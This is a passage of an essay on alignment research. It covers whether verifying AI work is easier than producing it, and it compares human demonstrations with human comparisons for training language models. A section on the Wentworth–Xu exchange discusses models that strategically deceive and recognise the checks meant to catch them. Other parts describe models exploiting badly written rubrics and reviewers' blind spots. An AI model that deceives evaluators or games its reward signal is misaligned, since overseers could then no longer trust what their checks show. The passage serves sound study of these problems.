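0.01 / (1 − 0.37) ≈ 1.6%.

A success would clear all 100 workers, but a failure is almost no evidence against any one of them. The same applies to an AI agent that takes a hundred steps on a project, if overseers judge only the outcome. They would need to judge each step separately, which requires knowing what it should achieve.

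This is the difficulty in Wentworth's example of the contractor. He outsources part of an app, gets back a big chunk of C code, and wants to know whether it does what he wants and is free of security holes. Formal verification tools are supposed to prove both mathematically, but they first need an exact statement of what the code should do. Even for a program that sorts a list, "the output is in ascending order" isn't enough, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. For a whole app, Wentworth says, writing such a statement takes at least as much work as writing the code. He also expects that a security expert would distrust the tool's assumptions. A proof might assume that attackers learn nothing from how long the program takes to run.

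He gives a version of the refrigerator example with the same problem. An AI shows him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is best for him by his long-term values. Even if every step followed, he couldn't accept the conclusion, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct.

The contractor example counts directly against the claim that checking work is easier than producing it, at least when the buyer wants a guarantee. A buyer who only wants to know whether the app is useful can try it out, which is still far easier than writing it.

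People who write code can stick to methods they understand, unlike people who review it. For example, a programmer who knows one safe way to store passwords will use it, but a reviewer may receive code that uses a method they have never seen.

This also bears on effort, but it compares writing something modest with checking something ambitious. One commenter formulated Christiano's side as the claim that, in many important conditions, evaluating something is easier than generating something equally complex. The reviewer could make the job easier by insisting on familiar methods, but would give up whatever the unfamiliar ones offer. Overseers who want a model to do better work than they could do themselves can't always insist on familiar methods.

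The size of the piece also affects how hard it is to review. One programmer in the discussion said that if a colleague writes the next step of his code, he is lost and would rather have done it himself. If the colleague finishes the whole thing, he can review it much faster than he could have built it. But he often can't tell whether a single feature was the right one to build without knowing the full plan, though a few months of watching users may settle that. He finds it even harder to judge whether the company is heading in the right direction, and would rather make that decision himself than approve someone else's.

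### One property that nobody can check

The sharpest exchange under the later post was with a commenter others call Mark, evidently Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. He accused Wentworth of arguing only that some properties are hard to verify, while relying on the stronger claim that all or most important properties are.

Wentworth answered that he doesn't need the bold claim. He argued that people can't safely outsource the work of aligning an AI system if even one of the properties it must have for them to survive it is hard to verify. His candidates were whether the system strategically deceives people, whether it builds another AI, and whether its notion of "human" or "dead" extends to new situations in a similar way to people's own. On reflection, he also endorsed one version of the bold claim, that hard-to-verify properties become the main bottleneck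 because people can generally outsource whatever is easy to verify.

The argument depends on there being some property whose failure ruins an output that is otherwise good. Not every flaw does this, since a refrigerator that hums too loudly still keeps the milk cold. But a summary of the blood-thinner leaflet can be short, clear and accurate in every sentence and still endanger a patient by leaving out the warning about ibuprofen. Overseers then have less reason to rely on checking, because they can judge 99 properties correctly and still misjudge the one that matters most. Checking may still take much less effort than producing.

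Xu replied that strategic deception is a large set of features, and that people can verify some of them. Each check then gives evidence about whether the system is dangerous. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a dangerous system would pass. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that their training method has produced a deceptive model. An honest model always passes their checks, and a deceptive one passes a quarter of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model is deceptive falls to

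(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) ≈ 6%.

If a deceptive model passes 90% of the time because it can recognise the checks, a pass lowers the probability that a model is deceptive only to 18%. More checks of the same kind would add little evidence, since a model that recognises some of them will probably recognise the rest.

A third participant guessed that Xu gave selecting against deception wherever people can verify it a better than 30% chance of working, and that Wentworth gave it less than 5%. Xu's reply was more pessimistic than the guess about him. He wrote that if developers are committed to building a powerful AI, what matters is the probability that it has some fatal property they can't find. He thought current understanding was so poor that selection would probably help very little, though he saw a decent chance that not much deception would arise in the first place. He thought it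 would be more useful to learn how prone a training process is to produce deceptive models, because developers could then change the process or stop until they understood more.

The third participant doubted that they would stop, and thought it more likely than not that an AI company would knowingly deploy many such models. He also distrusted a long run of good results, citing FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had looked like an excellent investment until it collapsed. But he noticed that he and Xu roughly agreed about the odds. Their disagreement therefore had little to do with how hard checking is compared with producing, and more to do with whether anyone would act on a warning.

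### Whether delegation depends on easy checking

Shah granted that he and Christiano might be fooling themselves, and that their intuitions might really come from the belief that checking is easy. But he didn't think this belief mattered much to his views. He assumed that AI progress would continue whatever he did and wouldn't come in very sudden jumps. At some point, people would have AI systems twice as smart as themselves and need to align systems four times as smart. If they had failed to align the first systems, more research by humans alone would be unlikely to change much. If they had succeeded, those systems' help would surely improve their odds.

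This argument doesn't require people to know which of the two situations they are in, which Wentworth thinks they can't find out. But it assumes they have no better option than to go on. If they could slow down, being unable to check would be a reason to do so, and Shah accepts that the difficulty of verification bears on whether to work on slowing AI progress.

In *rohinmshah's shortform*, a collection of his shorter posts, Shah compares handing alignment research to AI with hiring people. He wants to hire the most competent people he can, including people more competent than he is, although one risk is that a new colleague's work merely seems good to an employer who can't evaluate it well. He considers the risks more severe with AI, but doesn't think this changes his overall approach. Xu similarly thinks Christiano hires well because Christiano considers it hard to verify whether someone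 is good at their job.

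## The case for having people write the target answers

An overseer who may miss the flaws in a model's answers can write the answers instead. Someone who knows that a summary about blood thinners needs a warning about ibuprofen can include it. Writing the answers doesn't give overseers knowledge they lack, so the case for human-written targets rests mainly on the claim that demonstrations can teach a model things that comparisons can't, and that training a model to imitate them doesn't reward it for fooling anyone.

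### Answers the model never gives

A comparison only shows which of the available answers is better. Suppose a model includes the ibuprofen warning in one summary out of a million. If it writes 31,000 summaries, the number of prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, there is only a 3% chance that any of them has the warning.

In principle, a good enough reward could still fix this. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible result of RLHF is

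new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. A reward advantage of 13.8β would make up for odds of a million to one. But the training algorithm can't apply this formula directly. It samples answers and reinforces the ones that score well, so it can't reinforce an answer that never comes up. SFT doesn't have this problem. For a demonstration to which the model gives a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8, and training can start to reduce it at once.

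*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) supports the argument with theory. If the starting model is not much better than random guessing at producing an answer, making that answer likely may take exponentially many training steps. Two other papers address tasks where a program checks the answers and every answer the model samples is wrong, so there is no correct answer to reinforce. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) adds correct solutions based on expert data. *TREK* (2026) takes them from a stronger model, or from the same model with more context, and keeps those closest to what the model being trained already writes.

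The missing answer doesn't have to come from a person, as *TREK* illustrates. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (2026), a report on the winning entry in a robotics contest, gives another example. The organisers' demonstrations gave the robot's controller a starting point, but on some tasks they also limited it, because trying small variations never led to better strategies. The author used an AI coding agent to develop scripts that carried out those strategies using information hidden from the robot, then trained the controller on recordings of the scripts' runs.

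The argument is also weaker when a model succeeds occasionally. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained a small model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four whole numbers to make 24. The model solved 2% of the puzzles at first and 57.7% after reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. Comparisons can also improve a model in stages. If some summaries tell patients to ask about other medicines, overseers can prefer those, and the next version of the model may start naming ibuprofen. Demonstrations matter most where there are no such intermediate steps.

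### Imitation and blind spots

In SFT the target is a fixed text, and nobody judges what the model writes during training. If the human writers forget the ibuprofen warning in one summary out of ten, a model that imitates them perfectly will omit it equally often. Under RLHF, if reviewers like short summaries and overlook missing warnings, the model may learn to omit the warning nearly every time, because the shorter summaries get higher ratings.

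This protection disappears if a judge selects the targets. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers to a prompt, had a reward model choose the best, and used that answer as a target for SFT. The model then learns to imitate answers that a judge has already approved. Most of Llama 3's targets came from models, with only small amounts of human-curated data.

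### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

A personal writing style is probably easier to demonstrate than to pick out from a set of drafts. People who want emails in their own voice can supply a few they have written. If they instead have to choose between two drafts that both open with a stock phrase like "I hope this message finds you well", their choice conveys very little about how they write.

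*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method for this situation that needs fewer than ten demonstrations. It starts with brief supervised fine-tuning on them, and the model then writes several answers to the same prompts. DITTO assumes that all of these answers are worse than the person's own text and that later versions of the model write better than earlier ones. It therefore ranks the demonstrations first, followed by the model's answers from newest to oldest.

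The training pairs come from this ranking. In 70% of them a demonstration ranks above a current answer, in 20% a demonstration ranks above an older answer, and in 10% a newer answer ranks above an older one. The model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. It then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. Seven demonstrations with ten answers each give 70 pairs in the first round without anyone having to judge them.

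Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 20 writers of emails, blog posts and news articles, training on seven texts from each. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs was closer to something the writer had written. DITTO won an average of 77% of its comparisons with other methods, compared with 65% for SFT and 59% for GPT-4 with the same texts in its prompt. When the model wrote all its answers at the start instead of producing fresh ones during training, DITTO's win rate on the emails and blog posts fell from 70% to 57%.

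They also recruited 16 people, many of them PhD students, who each wrote four demonstration emails and then compared outputs for new tasks without knowing which method had produced each one. DITTO won 68.8% of these comparisons and SFT 55.5%. GPT-4 won 51.6% with the demonstrations in its prompt, but only 46.9% with instructions that the participants had written and refined themselves. The participants seem to have found it harder to describe what they wanted than to show it.

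The direct test of demonstrations against comparisons was much smaller. One of the paper's authors wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of answers from the starting model, Mistral 7B. DPO on those 500 pairs didn't get the model to match the demonstrated style. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations before it generated the pairs, so that the answers were closer to what the author wanted, but matching DITTO still took more than 500 comparisons.

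The researchers call this a preliminary approximation. It involved one person and one model, and its win rates came from 20 pairs of outputs, which gives a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. It also counts labels instead of time. If an email takes ten minutes to write and a comparison takes 30 seconds, four emails take 40 minutes and 500 comparisons take over four hours, so demonstrations would still take less time. But the task suits demonstrations unusually well because only one person can supply the standard for their own emails, whereas comparisons from thousands of people can help train a generally useful assistant.

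Later work got better results without training the model. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet with seven texts per author, along with the models' failed imitations and model-written explanations of what was wrong. An AI judge preferred the results to DITTO's 76.6% of the time on average, though DITTO used Mistral 7B, a much weaker model than the other two.

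The same judge compared each method's output with the authors' own texts. A win rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. DITTO won 25% of the time on emails and essays and 10% on news articles. Claude reached 54.5% and 57% with the new method, but only 0.5% and 10.5% without demonstrations. Cho and colleagues' results support the value of showing a model what one wants, but not the need for DITTO's training procedure.

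### When demonstrations nearly solve a task

In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) asked what reinforcement learning adds once a model has good demonstrations. They built 1,877 synthetic tasks about faulty AI training runs. The model sees each run's settings and log excerpts, and has to name the fault, calculate some quantities and correct the settings. A program computes the right answers and gives partial credit, up to a score of 1.

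In a pilot, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 0.311 on the hard tasks. One pass through 1,200 demonstrations raised its score to 0.785, while 15 steps of reinforcement learning from the same starting point left it at 0.314. Fifteen steps is very few, so the full study used 60. It also tested reinforcement learning after SFT:

| | Hard tasks | Tasks in unfamiliar forms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.309 | 0.340 |
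| Reinforcement learning only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

On the task types Sagtani and Garg chose in advance for their main test, reinforcement learning after SFT added 0.22 points out of 100 in the hard set (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points in the unfamiliar set (0.02 to 0.68). The second gain is probably real but tiny.

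The researchers' explanation, a hypothesis they haven't tested directly, is that the errors left after SFT were mostly systematic. The algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same task several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If all eight answers in a group contain the same mistake and score 0.75, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the fine-tuned model hadn't fully solved, its three test answers got identical scores.

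The study provides little evidence on whether people should write or judge, because people did neither. The demonstrations were the task generator's own answers, so they contained no mistakes and took almost no effort to produce. Human experts would have needed time to write 1,200 of them and would have made errors. The reward came from a program that had the correct answers. The study also used only one small model and a short training run.

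Cai and colleagues got the opposite result on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems. A larger model solved 44.2% of them at first, 42.3% after SFT on expert answers, and 66.2% after reinforcement learning with a checker. Those expert answers didn't include the reasoning behind them. In the fault-finding tasks, the demonstrations included the intermediate quantities, which may be why the model learned so much more from them.

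### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is nearly optimal. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* by alternating two steps. They trained a reward model to score each demonstration above the language model's current answer to the same prompt, then trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored higher. They then repeated both steps using the language model's new answers.

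On a set of dialogues, two rounds raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, from 5.37 to 6.60 out of 10. The reward model's average accuracy at identifying the better of two answers rose from 55.9% to 69.8%, but its accuracy on safety questions fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about as good as guessing. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had suggested a possible reason in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, which is that demonstrations alone don't show exactly where the boundary of permissible behavior lies. They recommend fitting the reward to demonstrations and comparisons together.

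Another experiment by Zeng and colleagues used 10,000 summaries as demonstrations, written by a larger model that had gone through RLHF. Human comparisons had therefore already influenced the demonstrations that were meant to replace them.

Cai and colleagues turned the same idea into a game. One model plays two roles. As the writer, it answers a question. As the critic, it sees this answer next to an expert's, reasons about them and says which is the expert's, or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for being right, and the writer earns one when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. Both can earn a smaller reward for a tie. The researchers compared this with SFT on the same expert answers. For poems, GPT-5 judged how often the model's poem beat the expert's:

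| | Countdown (smaller model) | DeepMath (larger model) | Poems (larger model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Learned critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Automatic checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | none exists |

In this method people only write answers, and the model does all the verifying. It learns much more from the same demonstrations than SFT does, but it loses SFT's protection against blind spots because the writer is rewarded for fooling a critic. The critic keeps learning and always has an expert answer for comparison, so a crude trick shouldn't work for long. But if the critic can't tell a complete proof from one with a subtle gap, training doesn't push the writer to close the gap.

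### The writer's skill as a limit

A common objection to imitation is that a model can't become better than the people it imitates. This is largely true of SFT, because the loss is lowest when the model produces the same mix of good and bad answers as the writers.

The limit matters less when the goal is to imitate a particular writer. If a model is meant to write emails like Alice's, her own emails are the best examples. The person being imitated may also be far more skilled than anyone the developers could hire. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of well-known authors. Readers with graduate training in writing preferred its imitations of those authors' styles to imitations by similarly trained writers about 74% of the time. Such fine-tuning requires far more text than prompting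 with a handful of examples, 583 times as much on average according to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026).

Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO can do better than its demonstrator under some conditions. This is guaranteed if

best achievable score − demonstrations' average score > α × (distance from the best model − distance from the starting model).

Here α is the strength of the penalty for drifting, the best achievable score already includes that penalty, and the distances measure how much the trained model's answers differ from those of the other two models. Roughly, the demonstrations have to leave room for improvement, and the trained model has to get close enough to the best model to improve on them. But DITTO always ranks the demonstrations first. If the model writes a better email than the person did, that ranking is wrong and training pushes the model back towards the worse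 email.

The limit is much more serious for tasks that people can't do, since they can't demonstrate a proof that they can't find. Even when people could do the work, it may take too long. Meta considered it largely impractical to have people annotate examples based on very long documents, and relied mainly on examples written by earlier versions of Llama 3.

### Editing answers and writing criteria

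Some methods combine writing with judging. Llama 3's annotators compared two answers, as Llama 2's had, but Meta then encouraged them to improve the one they preferred, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. The improved answer ranked above its original version, which ranked above the rejected answer.

Annotators verify when they choose an answer and notice what it lacks, and they generate when they write the missing part. If both summaries omit the warning about ibuprofen, an annotator who notices can add it, and the training data then contains an answer that neither model produced. An annotator who doesn't notice will improve the wording but leave the summary just as dangerous.

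To train Llama 3 to use tools such as search engines, annotators chose between two possible next messages, or edited one if both had major problems. The conversation continued from the chosen or corrected message, so later steps didn't build on mistakes the annotator had caught.

Edits also tend to stay close to what the model already writes, which may make them easier to learn from. *MInTRL* (2026) analyses corrections to a model's own attempts and finds that N corrections can reach answers up to (1/ν)ᴺ times less likely than the model's usual ones, where ν limits how unlikely each correction may be. If ν is 1%, two corrections can reach answers up to 10,000 times less likely. According to the same analysis, a model may no longer learn reliably from answers too far from its own.

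Overseers can also write a rubric and leave the answers to the model. A rubric for the leaflet summary might give five points for the ibuprofen warning, three for the correct dose and two for staying under 150 words. A 120-word summary with the right dose but no warning would get five out of ten. Writing the rubric is generation, and applying it is verification, which another person or a model can do. In one method that Cai and colleagues mention, a strong model writes the criteria as well, so people neither write the rubric nor apply it.

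Someone can list what a good summary needs without being able to write one that a worried patient can follow. The list also reminds the grader to look for the warning, however fluent the prose is. But a model trained on the scores can exploit badly written criteria. If the list only requires a mention of ibuprofen, a summary that calls ibuprofen safe earns the five points. Sagtani and Garg had a similar problem with an early version of their benchmark, whose prompts accidentally revealed the answers. A simple keyword rule got a perfect score, which fell to 0.296 after they fixed the leak.

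Criteria also don't help with answers the model never gives. If none of its summaries includes the warning, they all lose the same five points, and the model can't learn from those points that the warning is missing. An overseer would have to add the warning to at least one summary.

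## Why training moved from written examples to rankings

Demonstrations can teach a model answers it would never give on its own. Yet between 2017 and 2023, AI developers had their overseers spend more and more of their time comparing models' answers. The models improved by the developers' measures, but this does not establish that judgements train better models than demonstrations do, because none of the best-known experiments spent equal human effort on both.

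### A backflip that nobody could demonstrate

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train AI systems on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but may be unable to perform it. One task was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Moving its joints by hand would be very hard, and it was unclear how to write a formula that rewards a backflip.

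The researchers instead showed a person two clips of the robot's movements, each one to two seconds long. The person chose the better clip, called them equally good or declined to compare them. A reward model learned to predict these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, adjusted to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the robot's movements to raise the predicted reward, which produced new clips to compare. After the researchers had made 900 comparisons themselves, in less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright.

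A backflip has no score, so the team also used tasks that do have one and hid it from the algorithm. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. Contractors took three to five seconds over each comparison, and their answers ranged from half as useful as answers computed from the score to equally useful. Results on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the system beat one trained by the same algorithm on the game's own score. In Qbert, the system never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game confused people.

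The hidden scores showed whether people's judgements had led to the right behaviour without anyone having to judge again. But Christiano and colleagues didn't test comparisons against demonstrations, and where people can't demonstrate a task, only comparisons are available. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues combined the two on Atari games, which people can play. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), they first trained the system on human play, then added that play to the comparisons and automatically marked it as better. DITTO later did much the same with people's emails.

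### Better than the human summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied comparisons to summarizing, a task that people can do. They started with 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its author. They trained models to imitate these summaries, then trained some of them further with RLHF, using a reward model trained on 64,832 comparisons by paid labellers.

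The researchers measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the original poster wrote. A perfect imitator of the posters would score 50%. An RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) scored 61%, while an imitation model ten times its size scored 43%. A larger RLHF model wrote longer summaries, which labellers tended to prefer, but it still scored about 65% after the researchers corrected for length.

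Stiennon and colleagues suggest that imitation did worse because the supervised fine-tuning loss doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. The loss also rewards a model for assigning high probability to every written example, including the bad ones.

But the Reddit posters hadn't written their summaries to train an AI, and nobody had checked them closely. The labellers went through paid training, got regular feedback and lost the job if they did badly, so the comparison was between casual writing and careful judging. On a set of news articles, the same labellers even preferred the first three sentences of an article to the dataset's human-written summary. The researchers examined 20 cases where this preference was strong. In those cases, 13 of the human summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article.

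Stiennon and colleagues write that a fair test would have required a similar amount of labeller time spent on high-quality demonstrations, which they considered prohibitively expensive. Labellers had spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. In 3,000 hours, for example, they could have written 18,000 summaries at ten minutes each, and nobody knows how well a model trained on those would have done.

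### Rankings on top of demonstrations

With InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to requests of all kinds. They collected rankings for 33,000 prompts in addition to demonstrations. In 73.4% of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a model of the same size trained only on the demonstrations.

This shows that rankings added a great deal to the demonstrations, but not that they could have replaced them. InstructGPT started from the demonstration-trained model, so it benefited from both kinds of data. It also used about 12 times as much computing for this stage of its training. The researchers didn't try spending the rankers' time on more demonstrations. They wrote that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient way of providing an alignment signal", and suggested having people edit answers or write critiques.

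Three years after the work on summaries, Meta's Llama 2 team explicitly described the change of priorities. Touvron and colleagues report that many of them originally preferred written examples because each one contains more information. The team began with public collections of examples, but got notably better results after replacing millions of these with several thousand carefully written ones from its own contractors. Model quality still varied markedly with the company that supplied the writers.

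To check the data, the researchers compared the human answers in 180 examples with answers from a model trained on such data. To their surprise, the model's answers were often as good. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and moved their effort to comparisons, eventually collecting 1,418,091, or about 51 for every demonstration. They collected these in weekly batches, using answers from the latest models, because a reward model becomes less accurate when answers no longer resemble the ones it learned from.

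The 180 examples were a reason to stop buying demonstrations of the same quality, since a model learns little from answers no better than its own. They don't show that demonstrations in general had stopped being useful, because better writers might have produced answers that the model couldn't match. The team also doesn't report how often the model did as well as the humans, and it reached its verdict on the demonstrations by judging which answers were good.

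Demonstrations remained useful for particular skills. The team wrote about 1,000 examples of questions tied to dates, such as how long ago Barack Obama became president, and found that the model became good at organising its knowledge by time. Training on the model's own answers could also weaken a skill, as when one version, trained on the best answers from the version before it, got worse at writing rhymes. The researchers fixed this by bringing back the best answers from all earlier versions.

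### The same people as writers and as judges

Touvron and colleagues attribute the success of comparisons to how people write and judge. Even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, and a model trained to imitate them all learns from their worst answers too. It also can't write better than the best of them. Annotators are "arguably" more consistent when they compare two answers, so the reward model soon learns to give bad ones low scores. They can also recognise a better answer than they could write, just as people who can't paint can still appreciate and criticise art.

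A model trained to imitate written examples also learns their omissions, such as a forgotten ibuprofen warning. Training on comparisons can correct these omissions if annotators notice what is missing when comparing two summaries, but even annotators who judge consistently may keep overlooking the same thing.

The team didn't measure whether the same people judge more reliably than they write. Its data on reward models suggests that the advantage of judging depends on how much the two answers differ in quality. When annotators had called one answer significantly better, the reward model for helpfulness matched their choice 80.7% of the time. When they had called the difference negligible or were unsure, it matched only 54.7% of the time, close to chance. Annotators also agreed with each other more often on pairs with clear differences. As a model improves and its worst answers disappear,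 more pairs may be close in quality.

### What each label contains

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With N possible outcomes, a label can contain at most log₂(N) bits. A demonstration has no such simple limit, but its information content for a given model is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigned to the text. If the model finds each token about as hard to predict as a coin toss, that comes to one bit per token:

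| Label | Possible outcomes | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | 2 | at most 1 bit |
| The same choice with four degrees of preference | 8 | at most 3 bits |
| Ranking of four answers | 24 | at most 4.6 bits |
| Ranking of nine answers | 362,880 | at most 18.5 bits |
| Demonstration of 200 tokens | very many | 200 bits at one bit per token |

A ranking of four answers produces six pairs for training, but less than six bits of information. If A beats B and B beats C, the result for A and C adds nothing. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate examples, this overlap caused the reward model to overfit, or learn peculiarities of its training data, after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each ranking together.

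Errors reduce the information further. If a judge picks the better answer with probability p, one choice gives

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits about which answer is really better, assuming that either was equally likely to be. At 70% accuracy this is only 0.12 bits.

If each demonstration holds 200 bits, Llama 2's demonstrations contained more information than its comparisons. The 27,540 demonstrations would hold 5.5 million bits, while the choices in 1.4 million comparisons hold at most one bit each, or 1.4 million bits. Annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the response they chose, which could raise that limit to 4.3 million bits.

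Most of a demonstration's bits have little to do with quality, however. A leaflet summary can say "do not take ibuprofen" or "avoid ibuprofen", and SFT trains the model to reproduce whichever wording the writer chose. A comparison's single bit records which answer the judge thought was better. The answers compared are the model's own, so the comparison can correct mistakes the model is making now.

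Comparisons are also cheap to collect, at least on simple tasks. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons between short clips took about five hours, which would have cost $36 at the American minimum wage. Comparing two long answers properly takes much longer, so their figure is a poor guide to the cost of supervising a language model.

Developers can learn more from each comparison by choosing the pair well. If a reward model is already 95% sure of the result and that confidence is justified, asking a person provides about 0.3 bits of information on average. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, though on some tasks this made the results worse. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, used Thompson sampling, which picks at random one of the reward functions that fit the data so far and acts as if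 it were true. This keeps the system trying answers that might turn out to be good. Their system needed fewer comparisons than one that didn't explore this way, although an automated judge made the comparisons instead of people.

Richer judgements can also reduce the number of labels needed. Written feedback is a judgement too, but it contains far more than the one bit in a choice between two outputs. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people wrote feedback on 100 model summaries. A model used the feedback to revise the summaries, and the researchers fine-tuned on the best revisions. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, give or take five points, compared with 44% after fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries.

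### Why a simple rule for judging can help

The usual way of training on comparisons, which first trains a reward model on them, is also puzzling. The reward model adds no information about people's preferences, so training the language model directly on the comparisons should work at least as well.

Swamy and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions the two routes lead to the same model. The main condition is that every scoring rule the reward model could learn corresponds to a way of writing answers that the language model could learn, and vice versa. They then tested both routes with small open models called Pythia on the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected.

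One experiment compared two ways to train a language model on human comparisons of summaries. The direct route applied DPO to the comparisons. The indirect route first used them to train a reward model. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the language model on the best and the worst. Both routes started from the same model and used the same algorithm and number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the indirect route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. Adding the indirect route after the direct one also improved the model, without any new human data.

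One explanation is that the rule for judging is simpler to learn than the rule for writing, as a maze illustrates. Judging a path only requires knowing that it must reach the exit without passing through a wall, whereas walking the maze from any position requires knowing which way to turn on every square. A network could learn the rule for judging from a modest number of good and bad paths. A computer could then work out the turns by trying paths and scoring them, which would replace examples that people would otherwise have to provide.

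Some evidence suggests that the rule for judging summaries is simple. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of many summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the language model, and a much larger one did no better.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as complicated as writing. In one of two tests of this by Swamy and colleagues, the model wrote summaries of only two words, so writing a good one took little more than knowing which words deserve a high score. Adding the indirect route after direct training raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point.

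In the other experiment, they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a summary's words match those of a particular human-written summary. A perfect judge would have to know that human summary for every post, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. The indirect route brought no improvement. Another round of direct training raised the model's score slightly, so the model still had room to improve.

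The researchers also examined other explanations for the indirect route's advantage:

| Explanation | Evidence against it as the whole story |
|---|---|
| Fresh answers from the model are valuable in themselves | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so they add no information about people's preferences |
| The direct route lets the model drift too far from its starting point | Both routes used the same penalty for drifting, and the difference remained |
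| Additional examples make a good model easier to find | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | The indirect route still improved a directly trained model when all the training summaries came from a single model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which itself needs explaining |

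Swamy and colleagues claim that none of these factors accounts for all the results, but they don't claim to have ruled them out. Their own explanation fits all the results, but the experiments test small models on one kind of task and mostly rely on GPT-4o to judge which summary is better.

The study also doesn't settle whether to use demonstrations or comparisons, because both routes used comparisons. InstructGPT and the Reddit experiment added a new kind of label and, at the same time, replaced imitation with reinforcement learning on a learned reward. Some of the improvement may come from the switch to reinforcement learning, which can also improve results from demonstrations. Cai and colleagues, for example, got much better results from expert answers by training a critic on them than by imitating them.

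A rule for judging can also be simple and wrong. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether reward models preferred the improved versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, the larger reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators. It had partly learned that longer summaries are better.

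### Better according to whom

In the language experiments, researchers mostly measured success by collecting more human preferences. If judges overlook missing warnings during training and the final evaluation uses similar judges, a model that leaves warnings out can score well in both. Ouyang and colleagues also asked contractors who had supplied no training data to rank the models, and their rankings were similar to those of the contractors who had. This makes it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of particular people, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that most people make.

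InstructGPT improved on some measures that depend less on overall preference. When a task required it to use only the information in the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model OpenAI started from. But GPT-3 had no training on demonstrations or rankings, so the figures don't show which of the two helped.

Other results show that preference and quality don't always match. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length when a question had a fairly clear answer, and the researchers suspect that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility. When they tested how models continued potentially toxic text, the model trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic but also the one contractors liked least. The researchers suggest that its answers may have been very short or garbled, so low toxicity wasn't necessarily a sign of quality either.

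There is therefore strong evidence that adding comparisons to a model that has already learned from demonstrations produces answers people like considerably more. The evidence that comparisons beat demonstrations that cost the same is much weaker, and none of this establishes that the judgements were correct. Training can even exploit judges' mistakes, so a worse answer may get a higher score.

### Human data after Llama 2

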